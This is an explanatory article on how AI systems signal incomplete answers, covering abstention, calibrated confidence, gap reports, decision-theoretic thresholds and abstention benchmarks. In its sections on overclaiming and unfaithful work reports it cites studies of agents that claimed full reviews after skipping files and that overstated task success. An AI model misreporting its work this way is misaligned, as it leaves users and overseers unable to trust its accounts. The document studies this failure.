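# How AI systems signal that an answer is incomplete: abstention, calibrated confidence, gap reports and escalation

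## What makes an answer incomplete, and how a system can say so

An AI system can answer a question without having everything the answer depends on, and its reply may or may not show this. The system can signal the gap by saying "I don't know", giving a probability, listing missing documents, asking the user a question, or returning a code for other software to read. Most research on these signals concerns language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

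A language model learns from very large amounts of text how to continue a piece of writing, and so how to respond to a request. Developers then train it further by rewarding the outputs they want. The model's knowledge is limited to its training data, so developers often add retrieval, in which software searches a collection of documents and passes the relevant ones to the model along with the question. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or access to files, that works through a task step by step with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of the science by an international group of experts, uses "model" for the trained network and "system" for the product around it. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface and web access. Gaps can arise in either, so even a capable model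 will give a partial answer if the software around it fetches only half of the relevant documents.

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an AI system which suppliers breached their contracts. The company keeps its contracts and delivery records in five folders. The system can open folders 1, 2 and 3, where it finds breaches by two suppliers, Alder and Birch. Folder 4, which it cannot open, holds the evidence against a third supplier, Cedar.

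### Four sources of incompleteness

The manager's answer is incomplete because some of the evidence is out of reach. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) calls this authorization-limited evidence, meaning that the access controls work as intended and the system answers from the part of the record it may read. In one test task, a system must advise whether a business deal should go ahead. The documents it can read support proceeding with caution, but a restricted annex records an uninsured liability that makes blocking the deal the right recommendation. A system could cite every visible document accurately and still mislead the reader.

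An answer can be incomplete because the model lacks evidence or because it fails to use evidence it has. *Knowing What's Missing* (2025), a paper on question answering, treats this distinction as critical. If folder 2 records Birch's late deliveries and the model overlooks them, opening folder 4 will not help.

The manager's question is also incomplete. It doesn't specify a period or whether a delivery one day late counts as a breach. *Bridging the Detection-to-Abstention Gap in Reasoning Models under Insufficient Information* (Gu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls a question answerable when the information supplied determines exactly one valid answer, and underspecified otherwise. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also measures how much is missing. It defines *k* as the size of the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer, whatever those facts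 turn out to be. In its example, a model must identify an animal knowing only that it can swim, and the candidates are a shark, a dolphin, a penguin and a turtle. Learning whether the animal has gills, lays eggs and has feathers would distinguish all four, so *k* is 3, even though learning about the gills would be enough if the animal were the shark. By this measure, the manager's question has a *k* of 2.

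The model itself can also lack knowledge. A contract in folder 3 might require goods to meet an industry standard that changed after the model's training ended. The model could then read the contract but still be unable to judge whether the delivery complies. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) create such cases in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* by replacing a real name with an invented one. For example, a question about who wrote *Pride and Prejudice* becomes a question about *Starlight Reverie*, a novel that does not exist.

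An answer can also be incomplete because the agent stopped early, for example after three of five folders, all of which it could open. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) gave twelve models file-review tasks in which all the material fitted within each model's reading limit. They counted a file as having reached the model if the run's record showed even one distinctive line from it. By this lenient test, the agents missed at least one file in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final response either claimed a full review or didn't mention the gap.

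Coding agents also misreport their work in ordinary use. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, sampled 435 reports that agents had given to developers and found a false or unsupported claim in 37.24% of them. Not all such claims concern completeness, but in a separate collection of 339 claims that users had challenged and agents had then admitted or corrected, 69.3% overstated how far the task had succeeded. Because of how it was selected, this collection leans towards errors that users can spot.

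All four gaps can produce the same answer, that Alder and Birch breached their contracts, but each needs a different fix. If the system lacks knowledge, it needs a reference work or a better model. If the question is underspecified, the manager needs to clarify it. If a folder is locked, the system needs permission to open it, and if the work is unfinished, the system needs to continue. When a signal shows only that something is missing, the recipient has to guess which fix to try.

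### Six replies to one question

With folders 4 and 5 locked, the system could reply in any of these ways.

| Form of reply | What the manager receives | What the manager can do next |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | "Alder and Birch breached their contracts." | Treat it as the full list. Nothing prompts a check, and Cedar escapes. |
| Abstention | "I can't determine which suppliers breached their contracts." | Look elsewhere, without the two sound findings. |
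| Stated confidence | "Alder and Birch breached their contracts. Confidence: 70%." | Decide whether 70% is good enough, with no hint of where to look. |
| Gap report | "Alder and Birch breached their contracts. I could not open folders 4 and 5, so other suppliers may belong on the list." | Pursue the two firms now and request access to the two folders. |
| Asking or escalation | "I can't open folders 4 and 5. Can you grant access, or should I pass this to the contracts team?" | Grant access or hand the question over. The task waits in the meantime. |
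| Status field | The list of names, plus a field reading "incomplete: access denied" | Have software hold the result, retry, or route it to a person. |

The silent reply is an example of false completeness, which means presenting an incomplete result as if it were complete. None of its sentences are false, so a fact-checker who compared it with folders 1 to 3 would find no errors.

The confidence figure has a different weakness. Even when it is calibrated, so that it matches how often such answers prove right, it doesn't show which part of the answer is in doubt. Seventy per cent could be the chance that Alder and Birch are in breach, or the chance that nobody else is. A system might have good grounds for 95% on the first and 40% on the second.

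A gap report shows where an answer is incomplete. In the business-deal task, Tallam expects the report to name the missing annex, the restricted area that holds it, the reason for withholding an answer, and the claims that the gap affects. Listing the affected claims lets a reader keep using the rest of the answer. But a system can report a gap only if its input contains some sign of it. The manager's system has two folder names and two access errors, and Tallam's task includes a tracker document which states that restricted material lies outside the visible set. If the software had hidden folders 4 and 5 altogether, the model's input would have contained no sign of them.

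Commercial products have status fields, but these mostly record how text generation ended. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Stop reasons and fallback* pairs each code with an instruction. Under these instructions, developers use the response after a natural finish, raise the limit or continue after a cut-off at the length limit, and send the content back after a pause in a tool loop so that the model can go on. OpenAI lists four reasons for an incomplete response: an output length limit, a limit on the number of messages, a content filter, and new input that interrupts the response. None of them covers missing evidence. The silent reply about Alder and Birch would be marked as a normal completion, and a developer who wanted the field in the table would have to define it and find a reliable way to fill it.

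### Two opposite errors

A system can miss a gap or report one that isn't there. *Learning When Not to Decide* (2026), a study of AI systems that decide benefits claims, illustrates the first error. The researchers removed between one and four critical facts from case files. Almost all the models did reasonably well on complete files but fell below 35% accuracy on the incomplete ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5 returned "ineligible" in 94 of 139 incomplete cases, although none of the files contained a disqualifying fact.

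The opposite error would be to warn the manager about missing folders when all five were open. The manager would then waste time looking for a problem that doesn't exist. When a system declines a question it could have answered correctly, the error is called over-abstention.

Recall, precision and F1 measure how well a system reports gaps. Suppose a test contains 100 questions like the manager's, 20 of them with a real gap, and the system reports a gap on 25, correctly on 15 and wrongly on 10. Recall is the share of real gaps that the system reports, 15 of 20 or 75%. Precision is the share of its reports that are right, 15 of 25 or 60%. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), or about 67% here. It drops sharply if either precision or recall is low.

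A test of gap reporting needs both complete and incomplete questions. This test has 80 complete questions and 20 incomplete ones, so a system that always reported a gap would reach 100% recall but only 20% precision, for an F1 of 33%. On the incomplete questions alone, that system would score 100% on all three measures, while a system that never reported a gap would make no mistakes on the complete ones.

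Some scores also depend on the share of questions that have a gap. Suppose an office has a gap in only 40 of every 1,000 questions. At the same rates as before, the system from the example would catch 30 of them and raise 120 false alarms on the other 960, so its precision would fall from 60% to 20%. Itai and colleagues use the over-abstention rate, which is the share of answerable questions on which a model abstains and does not depend on how many questions have a gap. Only 14 of the 72 tasks in Tallam's benchmark are complete, so a system that declared every task incomplete would judge completeness correctly 81% of the time.

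*AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 263 tasks, each with one version in which the agent should act and another in which it should decline. The two versions differ by a single change, and an agent earns credit only if it handles both correctly. An agent that always acts or always declines therefore scores zero. One that ignores the content and acts with probability *p* would get both versions right with probability *p*(1 − *p*), which is at most 25%.

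### Detecting a gap and acting on it

The agent's working notes might contain the line "folders 4 and 5: access denied" while its final reply lists only Alder and Birch and doesn't mention the missing folders. Gu and colleagues measured this mismatch in reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. A second model checked those steps for signs that the first had recognised that information was missing, and human annotators validated its judgements. After reinforcement learning (training by reward) on questions with a missing premise, a Qwen3 model recognised the gap in 77.8% of underspecified questions and abstained in 63.6%. So in at least 14 of every 100 questions, it recognised the gap but still answered.

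*Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026) describes a test in which researchers withheld the second half of a user's last message. Gemini 3.5 Flash replied that the question seemed to be cut off, but it guessed the rest and gave a confident answer. The paper acknowledges that a clinician might accept conditional advice in that case, so some of these replies may be reasonable.

For agents, the timing of a report also matters. Liu and colleagues describe agents that cancel a flight, discover that no suitable replacement exists, and only then report the problem to a traveller who now has no booking. Huang and colleagues found that models recognise a need for more information but underestimate how much they need. On logic problems with two missing facts, the models' estimates were too low about four times as often as they were too high.

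The reverse mismatch is harder to see. A model may abstain because a question resembles others on which its training rewarded abstaining, even if nothing inside it tracks the locked folder. Abstention scores measure behaviour, so neither a high score nor a low one establishes whether the model registered the gap.

### Abstention and refusal

If the company had instructed its system never to accuse a named firm of breach, the system would decline the manager's question even with all five folders open. This would be refusal, which means declining because a policy forbids the answer, rather than abstention, which means declining because the system does not know or cannot tell. A rough way to distinguish them is to check whether the missing information would change the reply. In Tallam's business-deal task, a policy requires the system to withhold any recommendation while the annex is out of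 reach. This still counts as abstention because the annex would change the reply.

Much of the literature uses the word "abstention" for both. *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, defines abstention as refusing to answer a query and traces it to the query, the model's knowledge or human values. Itai and colleagues use the same scheme, and their experiments give it some support. When they altered the internal activity of a small model, Qwen3-4B, to make it decline more or less often for one of these causes, its behaviour on the others also changed.

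The merged category is still a poor guide for measuring signals of incompleteness. Before any alteration, Qwen3-4B declined every harmful request in the test, while its abstention on ambiguous questions and invented names had room to rise. An average over the three would have made the model look better at handling missing information than it was, because of its safety training. Commercial status codes can cause the same confusion. According to Anthropic's *handling stop reasons*, safety classifiers trigger the "refusal" code, and the attached details name a policy category. A model that ends its reply with "I don't know" has finished normally, and no code distinguishes that reply from one that answers the question.

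## What theory says about when to answer, abstain or claim completeness

Decision theory gives a simple rule for whether a system should answer or abstain, based on how likely its answer is to be right and how much worse a wrong answer would be than none. The rule is enough for a question with one answer, such as whether Alder breached its contract, but not for a question that asks for a list.

### The answer-or-abstain rule

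Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0 and an abstention earns *t*, a number between 0 and 1. If an answer has probability *p* of being right, answering earns *p* points on average, while abstaining always earns *t*. The system should therefore answer only when *p* is greater than *t*. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits this rule to C. K. Chow, who published it in 1970 for pattern recognition systems.

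Exams usually apply the same rule by penalising wrong answers. Subtracting *t* from all three scores and dividing by 1 − *t* gives 1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −*t*/(1 − *t*) for a wrong answer. Neither step changes whether answering or abstaining has the higher average score, so the best choice is the same under both schemes.

At *t* = 0.75, a system with a 60% chance of being right would average 0.6 points by answering and get 0.75 by abstaining. On the penalty scale, a wrong answer loses 3 points, so answering averages 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 points, against 0 for abstaining. The system should abstain on either scale. If *t* were 0.5, a wrong answer would lose only 1 point, answering would average 0.2 points, and the system should answer.

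The right value of *t* depends on the consequences. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast an invented expansion of an acronym, which does little harm, with a false figure for an elevator's capacity. The purchasing manager might want a threshold of 0.9 before sending a supplier a formal accusation, and a much lower one for choosing which delivery records to read next.

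*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) describes a method for cases where nobody can quantify the harm of an error. The developer sets the highest acceptable error rate among the answers given, and the system answers as many questions as it can within that limit.

Chow's rule also assumes that *p* is accurate. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that the rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. If a system reports 80% confidence on answers that are right 60% of the time, those answers will all clear the 0.75 threshold and lose an average of 0.6 points each. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of input. The manager could, for example, set a higher threshold for the types of contract on which the system is overconfident.

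### Answer rate against accuracy

Raising the confidence threshold makes a system answer less often and, if its confidence carries any information about correctness, more accurately. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, call this the risk-coverage trade-off. Coverage is the share of questions the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those answers.

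The trade-off between answering more questions and making fewer errors depends on how well a system's confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones. Take a system that would get 75 of 100 questions right if it answered them all. With a perfect ranking, it could answer exactly those 75 and make no errors. With a random ranking, abstaining on half the questions would still leave about a quarter of its answers wrong. This ranking ability is called discrimination, and AUROC measures it as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

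Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, estimated how many right answers a model loses when its confidence ranks answers imperfectly. In the studies they reviewed, AUROC on realistic factual questions mostly fell between 0.70 and 0.85. They then simulated a model with a 25% error rate and an AUROC of 0.71. Cutting its error rate to 5% meant discarding 52% of its right answers, or 39 of the 75 in the example above. The loss was still about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85, and it fell below 5% only at 0.95 or more. The exact losses for a real model would depend on how its confidence scores are distributed.

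### Calibration and the Brier score

The simulated model was well calibrated, which shows that calibration and discrimination are different properties. A system that reports 60% confidence on every answer and is right 60% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't help anyone choose which answers to trust. Conversely, halving every confidence score ruins the calibration but leaves the ranking, and so the AUROC, unchanged. Kalai and colleagues give an extreme case of a model that has zero calibration error because it is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence.

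The Brier score takes both properties into account. It is the squared difference between the stated confidence *q* and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If the true chance of being right is *p*, the expected score is

*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*).

Only the first term on the right depends on what the system reports, and it is smallest when *q* = *p*. A scoring rule like this one, where reporting the true probability gets the best expected score, is called proper. Many reasonable-looking rules are not proper, including the absolute difference between confidence and outcome, shown here for an answer with a 60% chance of being right.

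| Stated confidence | Expected Brier score | Expected absolute difference |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.28 | 0.52 |
| 60% | 0.24 | 0.48 |
| 90% | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

If an answer has a 60% chance of being correct, a model gets its best expected Brier score by stating 60% confidence. Scoring by the absolute difference between confidence and outcome rewards overclaiming, because the expected score keeps improving as stated confidence rises to 100%. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses the Brier score in training for this reason.

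Discrimination improves the Brier score too. The system that always reports 60% averages 0.24. Another system might report 90% on half its answers and 30% on the other half, and be calibrated on both. It would also be right 60% of the time overall, but it would average 0.15.

The Brier score is directly linked to the answer-or-abstain rule. If a system uses its stated confidence *q* to decide whether to answer at every possible threshold from 0 to 1, the average number of points it earns is (1 + *y* − Brier score)/2, where *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Only an honest probability leads to the right decision at every threshold, because overstating confidence makes the system answer at some thresholds where it should abstain, and understating it makes the system abstain at some where it should answer.

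### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most tests of language models count the share of questions answered correctly, so an abstention scores the same as an error. In the terms above, *t* is 0, and any answer with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue that this scoring helps explain why models still hallucinate, or produce plausible falsehoods. Developers choose training methods and models partly by test scores, which favour guessing.

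The 2026 version by Kalai and colleagues compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and abstained on the rest. o4-mini has the higher accuracy, but deducting one point for each error would give it a score of −56.2 per 100 questions, compared with −4.8 for GPT-5-mini.

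They also examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies out of 10. Under its instructions, a reply that doesn't help the user gets 3 or 4 and a fair reply with factual errors gets 5 or 6, so an abstention could still score below a hallucination.

Hallucinations persist because of how models are graded, but Kalai and colleagues trace their origin to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to imitate text. Some facts, such as the birthdays of private individuals, follow no learnable pattern. Their proof uses the language model as a classifier that accepts a statement as valid if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The model then generates errors at a rate at least roughly twice the classifier's error rate. For patternless facts, the bound depends on what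 share of them appear exactly once in the training text. If 20% of birthdays do, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the training text contains no errors.

The bound applies to models whose probabilities match the frequencies in the text. It would not apply to a model that always replied "I don't know", so later training could in principle replace the errors with abstentions. Kalai and colleagues say that right-or-wrong grading discourages developers from training models to abstain.

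Kalai and colleagues propose stating the scoring rule in the question. For example, the prompt could instruct the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because an error loses 3 points and "I don't know" scores 0. (The 2025 preprint prints this penalty as 2, but its formula gives 3, as does the published version.) They call such questions "open rubric" and want them in mainstream tests, because a few specialised hallucination tests would not outweigh the many that reward guessing. Some human exams, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT, have likewise penalised wrong answers and told candidates so.

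Stating the threshold in the prompt also makes comparisons between models fairer. Under OpenAI's published guidance for its models, a correct answer is better than no answer, and no answer is better than a wrong one. Every threshold strictly between 0 and 1 fits that ranking, so two models could follow it and still abstain at very different rates. When the threshold is stated, one model can do best at every threshold by adjusting how often it answers.

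According to Moon, a model can make this adjustment only if it has the option to abstain, has a usable estimate of its chance of being right, and compares that estimate with the threshold. If its estimates stay fixed, it should never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. In Kalai and colleagues' trial, four models abstained more as the threshold rose but still answered too often at the higher thresholds.

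Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that users rarely state a confidence threshold. A model that does well on open-rubric questions, which spell out how answers are scored, may therefore still misjudge the stakes in ordinary use.

### Objections to the incentive account

Ackermann and Emanuilov (*Incentives or Ontology?*, 2025) argue that hallucination comes from the transformer, the network design behind most current language models. A transformer always produces a continuation, and they say it has no internal way to detect that it has moved beyond the facts. If they are right, better scoring could make a model write "I don't know" more often without helping it choose the right moments. They cite their own experiments, in which an external module prevented every false answer by checking claims against a structured store of facts and forcing the system to abstain when a claim failed.

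OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research for general readers, answers the broader claim that hallucination is inevitable by pointing out that models can abstain when uncertain. This settles part of the dispute, because "I don't know" is itself a continuation, and Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce it. The remaining dispute is whether anything in the model distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC values that Yona and colleagues collected suggest that something does, though not well enough to remove most errors without also withholding many correct answers. An external module doesn't solve this either, because it can only confirm claims that its store of facts covers.

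Yona and colleagues object that better incentives can move a model to another point on its trade-off curve, but the curve itself improves only if the model gets better at telling right answers from wrong ones. They would add a third option, answering with a hedge. If a model has 100 answers that are each 60% likely to be right, abstaining on all of them loses about 60 right answers, whereas hedging keeps them and warns the reader. The hedge has to vary with the model's confidence on each question, because a warning attached to every answer carries no information. Hedging also doesn't help with errors the model is confident about.

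Kalai and colleagues accept that not every response fits the categories of right, wrong and "I don't know". They mention that a model can also signal uncertainty by hedging, leaving out doubtful details or asking questions. Yona and colleagues add that a hedge should show why the model is unsure.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) points out that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and the reward for guessing as causes of hallucination but do not separate their effects by experiment. The incentive argument shows that guessing raises a model's expected score under accuracy scoring, but not how much less any particular model would hallucinate if the scoring changed.

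Wei Xing, writing for *The Conversation*, doubts that developers will want the change, because users like confident answers and checking for uncertainty takes extra computation. The trial by Kalai and colleagues supports the point about computation. Their method for reducing errors takes three calls to the model instead of one, two to generate answers and a third to check whether they agree. The objection about users is weaker. A product for casual questions could use a low threshold, and Yona and colleagues note that a long answer can flag one doubtful date or line of code without hedging the rest.

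### What conformal methods guarantee

Thresholds work only as well as the confidence scores they are applied to. Conformal methods from statistics offer a guarantee that holds even if those scores are not calibrated.

Suppose a developer has 99 past questions with known answers. For each one, the developer scores how badly the system rated the correct answer, for example as 1 minus the probability it gave that answer. The 90th smallest of these scores becomes the cutoff. For a new question, the system returns every candidate answer that scores at or below the cutoff. If the new question resembles the old ones, its correct answer's score is equally likely to have any rank among all 100, so the returned set has at least a 90% chance of including that answer. A weak model gets the same guarantee as a strong one but has to return larger sets.

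A related procedure sets a threshold for abstaining. To keep the chance of a wrong answer to the next question at or below 5%, the developer chooses the lowest confidence threshold at which the system gives no more than four wrong answers on the 99 past questions. The calculation adds one error as a safety margin, making five in 100. The 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines to answer. A system that answered one question in ten and got half of those answers wrong would therefore meet the target, although users could not rely on its answers.

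Both guarantees assume exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the old and new questions is equally likely. Random draws from one unchanging source satisfy this. The assumption fails if the company starts buying from a new country, if the developer calibrated on easy questions, or if people ask harder questions once they trust the system. The 90% figure may then be wrong, and the output would not show the error.

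Moon saw the same weakness in a simpler, non-conformal method that adjusted a model's confidence using questions with known answers and then applied a threshold. When Moon made the adjustment on one set of factual questions and tested it on another, the method did worse at a threshold of 0.75 than instructing the model to reply with either an answer or "I abstain".

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee applies only on average across questions. A system could include the correct answer 98% of the time for questions about standard contracts, which make up four-fifths of the total, and 58% of the time for the rest, and still reach 90% overall. The past answers also have to be right. If the people who prepared them had never opened folder 4 either, they would have recorded "Alder and Birch" as the correct answer, and the guarantee would only be about how often the system matches that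 incomplete record.

### Completeness as a separate quantity

The incentive account has a similar limitation. For long answers, Kalai and colleagues suggest counting a response as an error if it contains any falsehood. The reply that leaves out Cedar without saying so would pass that test.

A larger list makes the difference clearer. Suppose 20 suppliers breached their contracts and the system names eight, each with a 99% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, there is a 92% chance that all eight names are correct. Even then, the list contains only 40% of the suppliers the manager asked for. Checking the eight names more carefully could raise their accuracy to 100%, but the list would still omit the other 12 suppliers.

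The answer-or-abstain rule can produce such a list by itself. If the system applies a threshold of 0.9 to each one, it will leave out every supplier whose chance of being in breach is 90% or less. Each omission is an abstention on one supplier, but the manager sees only the names that passed.

Confidence in the names on a list doesn't show whether the list is complete, because completeness depends on the names left out. Suppose a system lists suppliers that are in breach and is 99% sure of each one. It also considered 12 other suppliers and reasonably left them out, because each had only a 10% chance of being in breach. If those chances are independent, the probability that none of the 12 belongs on the list is 0.9^12, or about 28%, so the system should be only 28% sure that the list is complete.

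That calculation covers only the suppliers the system considered. Statistical methods can estimate what a search hasn't reached. One, which goes back to Alan Turing and inspired the bound on birthdays, uses the share of observations that occur exactly once. If a random sample of 50 breach records includes five suppliers that each appear once, about 10% of further records should involve a supplier not seen so far. The method relies on random sampling, but a locked folder is not a random omission, and Folder 4 could hold all the serious disputes.

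Database researchers distinguish two ways to interpret a missing record. Under a closed-world assumption, anything the database doesn't list is false, while under an open-world assumption it is unknown. If Cedar is absent from the breach records, only the closed-world assumption justifies concluding that Cedar had no breaches. *When Absence Is Evidence* (Min, Edemacu and colleagues, 2026) takes this distinction from a 2024 survey of knowledge bases by Razniewski and colleagues. Many databases are complete in some areas and incomplete in others, so researchers also use completeness statements to mark the complete parts. For example, a statement might specify that a table lists every late delivery in 2025 by suppliers in Germany. The closed-world assumption is then safe only for 2025 deliveries by those suppliers.

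Min and colleagues turn this into a test for negative answers. The evidence must be complete for a scope that contains everything the question asks about. In their example, a user asks whether any paper at a conference, in any track, had a certain phrase in its title, and none of the titles shown contains it. The answer is no if those titles are the official index of the whole conference, but unknown if they are the top 20 search results. It is also unknown if they are the official index of the main track alone, because that index is complete only for the main track and the question covers every track.

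How much a gap matters therefore depends on the question. Folder 1 might be enough to show that at least one supplier breached its contract, unless a locked folder contains a waiver. Establishing which suppliers did, how many did, or that no others did requires evidence that covers every supplier.

Chow's rule can handle completeness if the system treats "this list is complete" as a separate claim. At a threshold of 0.75, the system in the larger example should give the eight names, since each has a 99% chance of being right, but should not call the list complete, since the chance of that is 28% at best. A Brier score could also reward an honest estimate of the probability that the list is complete. However, someone would first have to find out whether it was complete, which is harder than grading the names. A grader can check eight names against eight contracts, but has to know about all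 20 breaches to see that 12 are missing.

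## Tests of whether models abstain when they should

The usual way to test abstention is to mix answerable questions with unanswerable ones and count how often a model declines each kind. The design goes back to SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading test that added over 50,000 questions that looked much like the answerable ones but had no answer in the accompanying passage. The scores are the recall, precision and over-abstention rate described earlier, with abstentions counted in place of gap reports.

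A model should abstain when nobody could answer the question from the information given, and when an answer exists but the model doesn't know it. Researchers can create the first situation by deleting a necessary fact, which makes the question unanswerable for every model. Gaps in knowledge differ between models, so testers can find them only by questioning each model.

### Questions that nobody could answer

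*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions in total. It groups the datasets into six kinds, which overlap somewhat. The examples here are illustrations, not items from the test.

| Kind of question | Why a definite answer is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Answer unknown | Nobody has an agreed answer, and more detail wouldn't help | Is there life elsewhere in the galaxy? |
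| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | Why did Einstein turn down his Nobel Prize? |
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | Who won last week's election? |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | Which city is the nicest to live in? |
| Underspecified context | The background leaves out a necessary fact | Ana buys seven pens. What does she pay? |
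| Underspecified intent | The user could mean several things | How far is it to Springfield? |

For mathematics and science, the researchers made their own unanswerable questions from three well-known tests. They took problems that give background before asking a question, and deleted the background. For example, a word problem about the price of pens would be cut to "What does she pay?"

*AbstentionBench* used a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge whether each reply was an abstention, and the model agreed with human labels 88% of the time. Replies counted as abstentions if they said "I don't know", added caveats, pointed out a false assumption or answered only part of the question, so a high score can come from hedged answers as well as from refusals to commit. According to the Stanford AIMS Lab's *AbstentionBench* page, the published results are summary scores without a label for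 each reply, so anyone who wants to check the judge's decisions would have to run the models again.

Recall ranged from nearly perfect on a set of questions with no known answer to close to zero on MediQ, a set of medical questions. The models had trouble with every kind of question except those with unknown answers. Precision was generally high, so the models typically erred by answering when they should have abstained. Model size made almost no difference on average, even between Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

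Higher accuracy on answerable questions did not guarantee better abstention either. The more accurate models abstained better on the stripped-down word problems but worse on questions about recent events.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that two reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 Distill and s1.1, abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were trained from. Abstention fell even in mathematics and science, where s1.1 gave more correct answers than its predecessor. When the researchers let s1.1 reason for longer, its accuracy rose, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse depending on the dataset. When a question lacked necessary background, the models often invented it and solved the resulting problem.

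Two pairs of models are limited evidence about reasoning training in general, but a third comparison gave a similar result. The developers of Tülu 3 released versions of their model from successive stages of training. Abstention mostly improved during the early stages, then declined after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Kirichenko and colleagues suspect that rewarding clear-cut correct answers caused the decline, though they didn't test this directly. Their results for OpenAI's o1 at different levels of reasoning effort were mixed.

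The written reasoning contained more signs of doubt than the final answers, which fits the gap between detecting and acting that Gu and colleagues measured. Telling models when to abstain raised recall for both ordinary and reasoning models, with little loss of precision.

These models date from 2024 and early 2025. Wizwand's *Abstention on AbstentionBench UMWP*, a results page covering a set of unanswerable word problems, gives some scores for later models. In May 2026, GPT-5.2 had a recall of 67.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 both had 62.3%, all with perfect precision. The percentages match 36 and 33 out of 53 questions, so GPT-5.2's lead may be three questions. The three later models answered about a third of the unanswerable problems, while getting at least 95% of the answerable ones right.

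### Questions the model may not know

Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, test gaps in knowledge with 6,000 short factual questions on 42 topics, from law and health to software engineering. The models can't search the web. Their instructions are to answer only if confident, because abstaining is better than being wrong. Another model then marks each reply as correct (*c*), partially correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or an abstention (*a*), and the overall score is

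100 × (*c* − *i*) / (*c* + *p* + *i* + *a*).

A wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, and an abstention scores 0. Under Chow's rule, the best confidence threshold for answering is therefore 0.5, although the models' instructions don't include this number.

The net score combines a model's accuracy with how often it gives a wrong answer when it doesn't get a question fully right. Jackson and colleagues also report these separately. Accuracy is *c* divided by the total. The hallucination rate, *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*), is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model didn't get fully right. If *A* is accuracy and *H* is the hallucination rate, the net score is 100 × (*A* − *H*(1 − *A*)), so any two of the figures determine the third.

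When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a program that declined every question, and therefore scored zero, would have come fourth. Scores have since risen steeply. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis, which runs the test, introduced a new version without the questions that had become too easy, and most models score lower on it. In the table, "about" and "at most" mark values calculated from the published ones.

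| Model | Version | Accuracy | Unknowns answered wrongly | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | about 49% | 4.8 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 81% | about −10 |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | 1 | 57% | about 86% | 20 |
| GPT-6 Astra (high) | 1 | at most 65% | at most about 60% | 44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 1 | 67.2% | 72.6% | 43 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 1.1 | 79% | about 57% | 67 |
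| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 1.1 | at most about 65% | 4% | at most 64 |

The figures for GPT-5.5 come from an earlier Artificial Analysis leaderboard. A later one gives the score of GPT-6 Astra, a predecessor of OpenAI's current GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6 Astra isn't among the three highest accuracies listed there, so its accuracy is at most 65%, the lowest of the three. The limits for Gemini 4 follow in the same way from the current leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, where settings of Claude Fable 5.2 take the top three places and the third has a net score of 64.

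On the first version of the test, Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Claude 4.1 Opus only because its accuracy was nearly double. When it didn't answer correctly, it more often gave a wrong answer instead of abstaining. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 also answered slightly more questions correctly than Fable 5 but had a higher hallucination rate, 72.6% against 63.6%, and that the two effects cancelled out.

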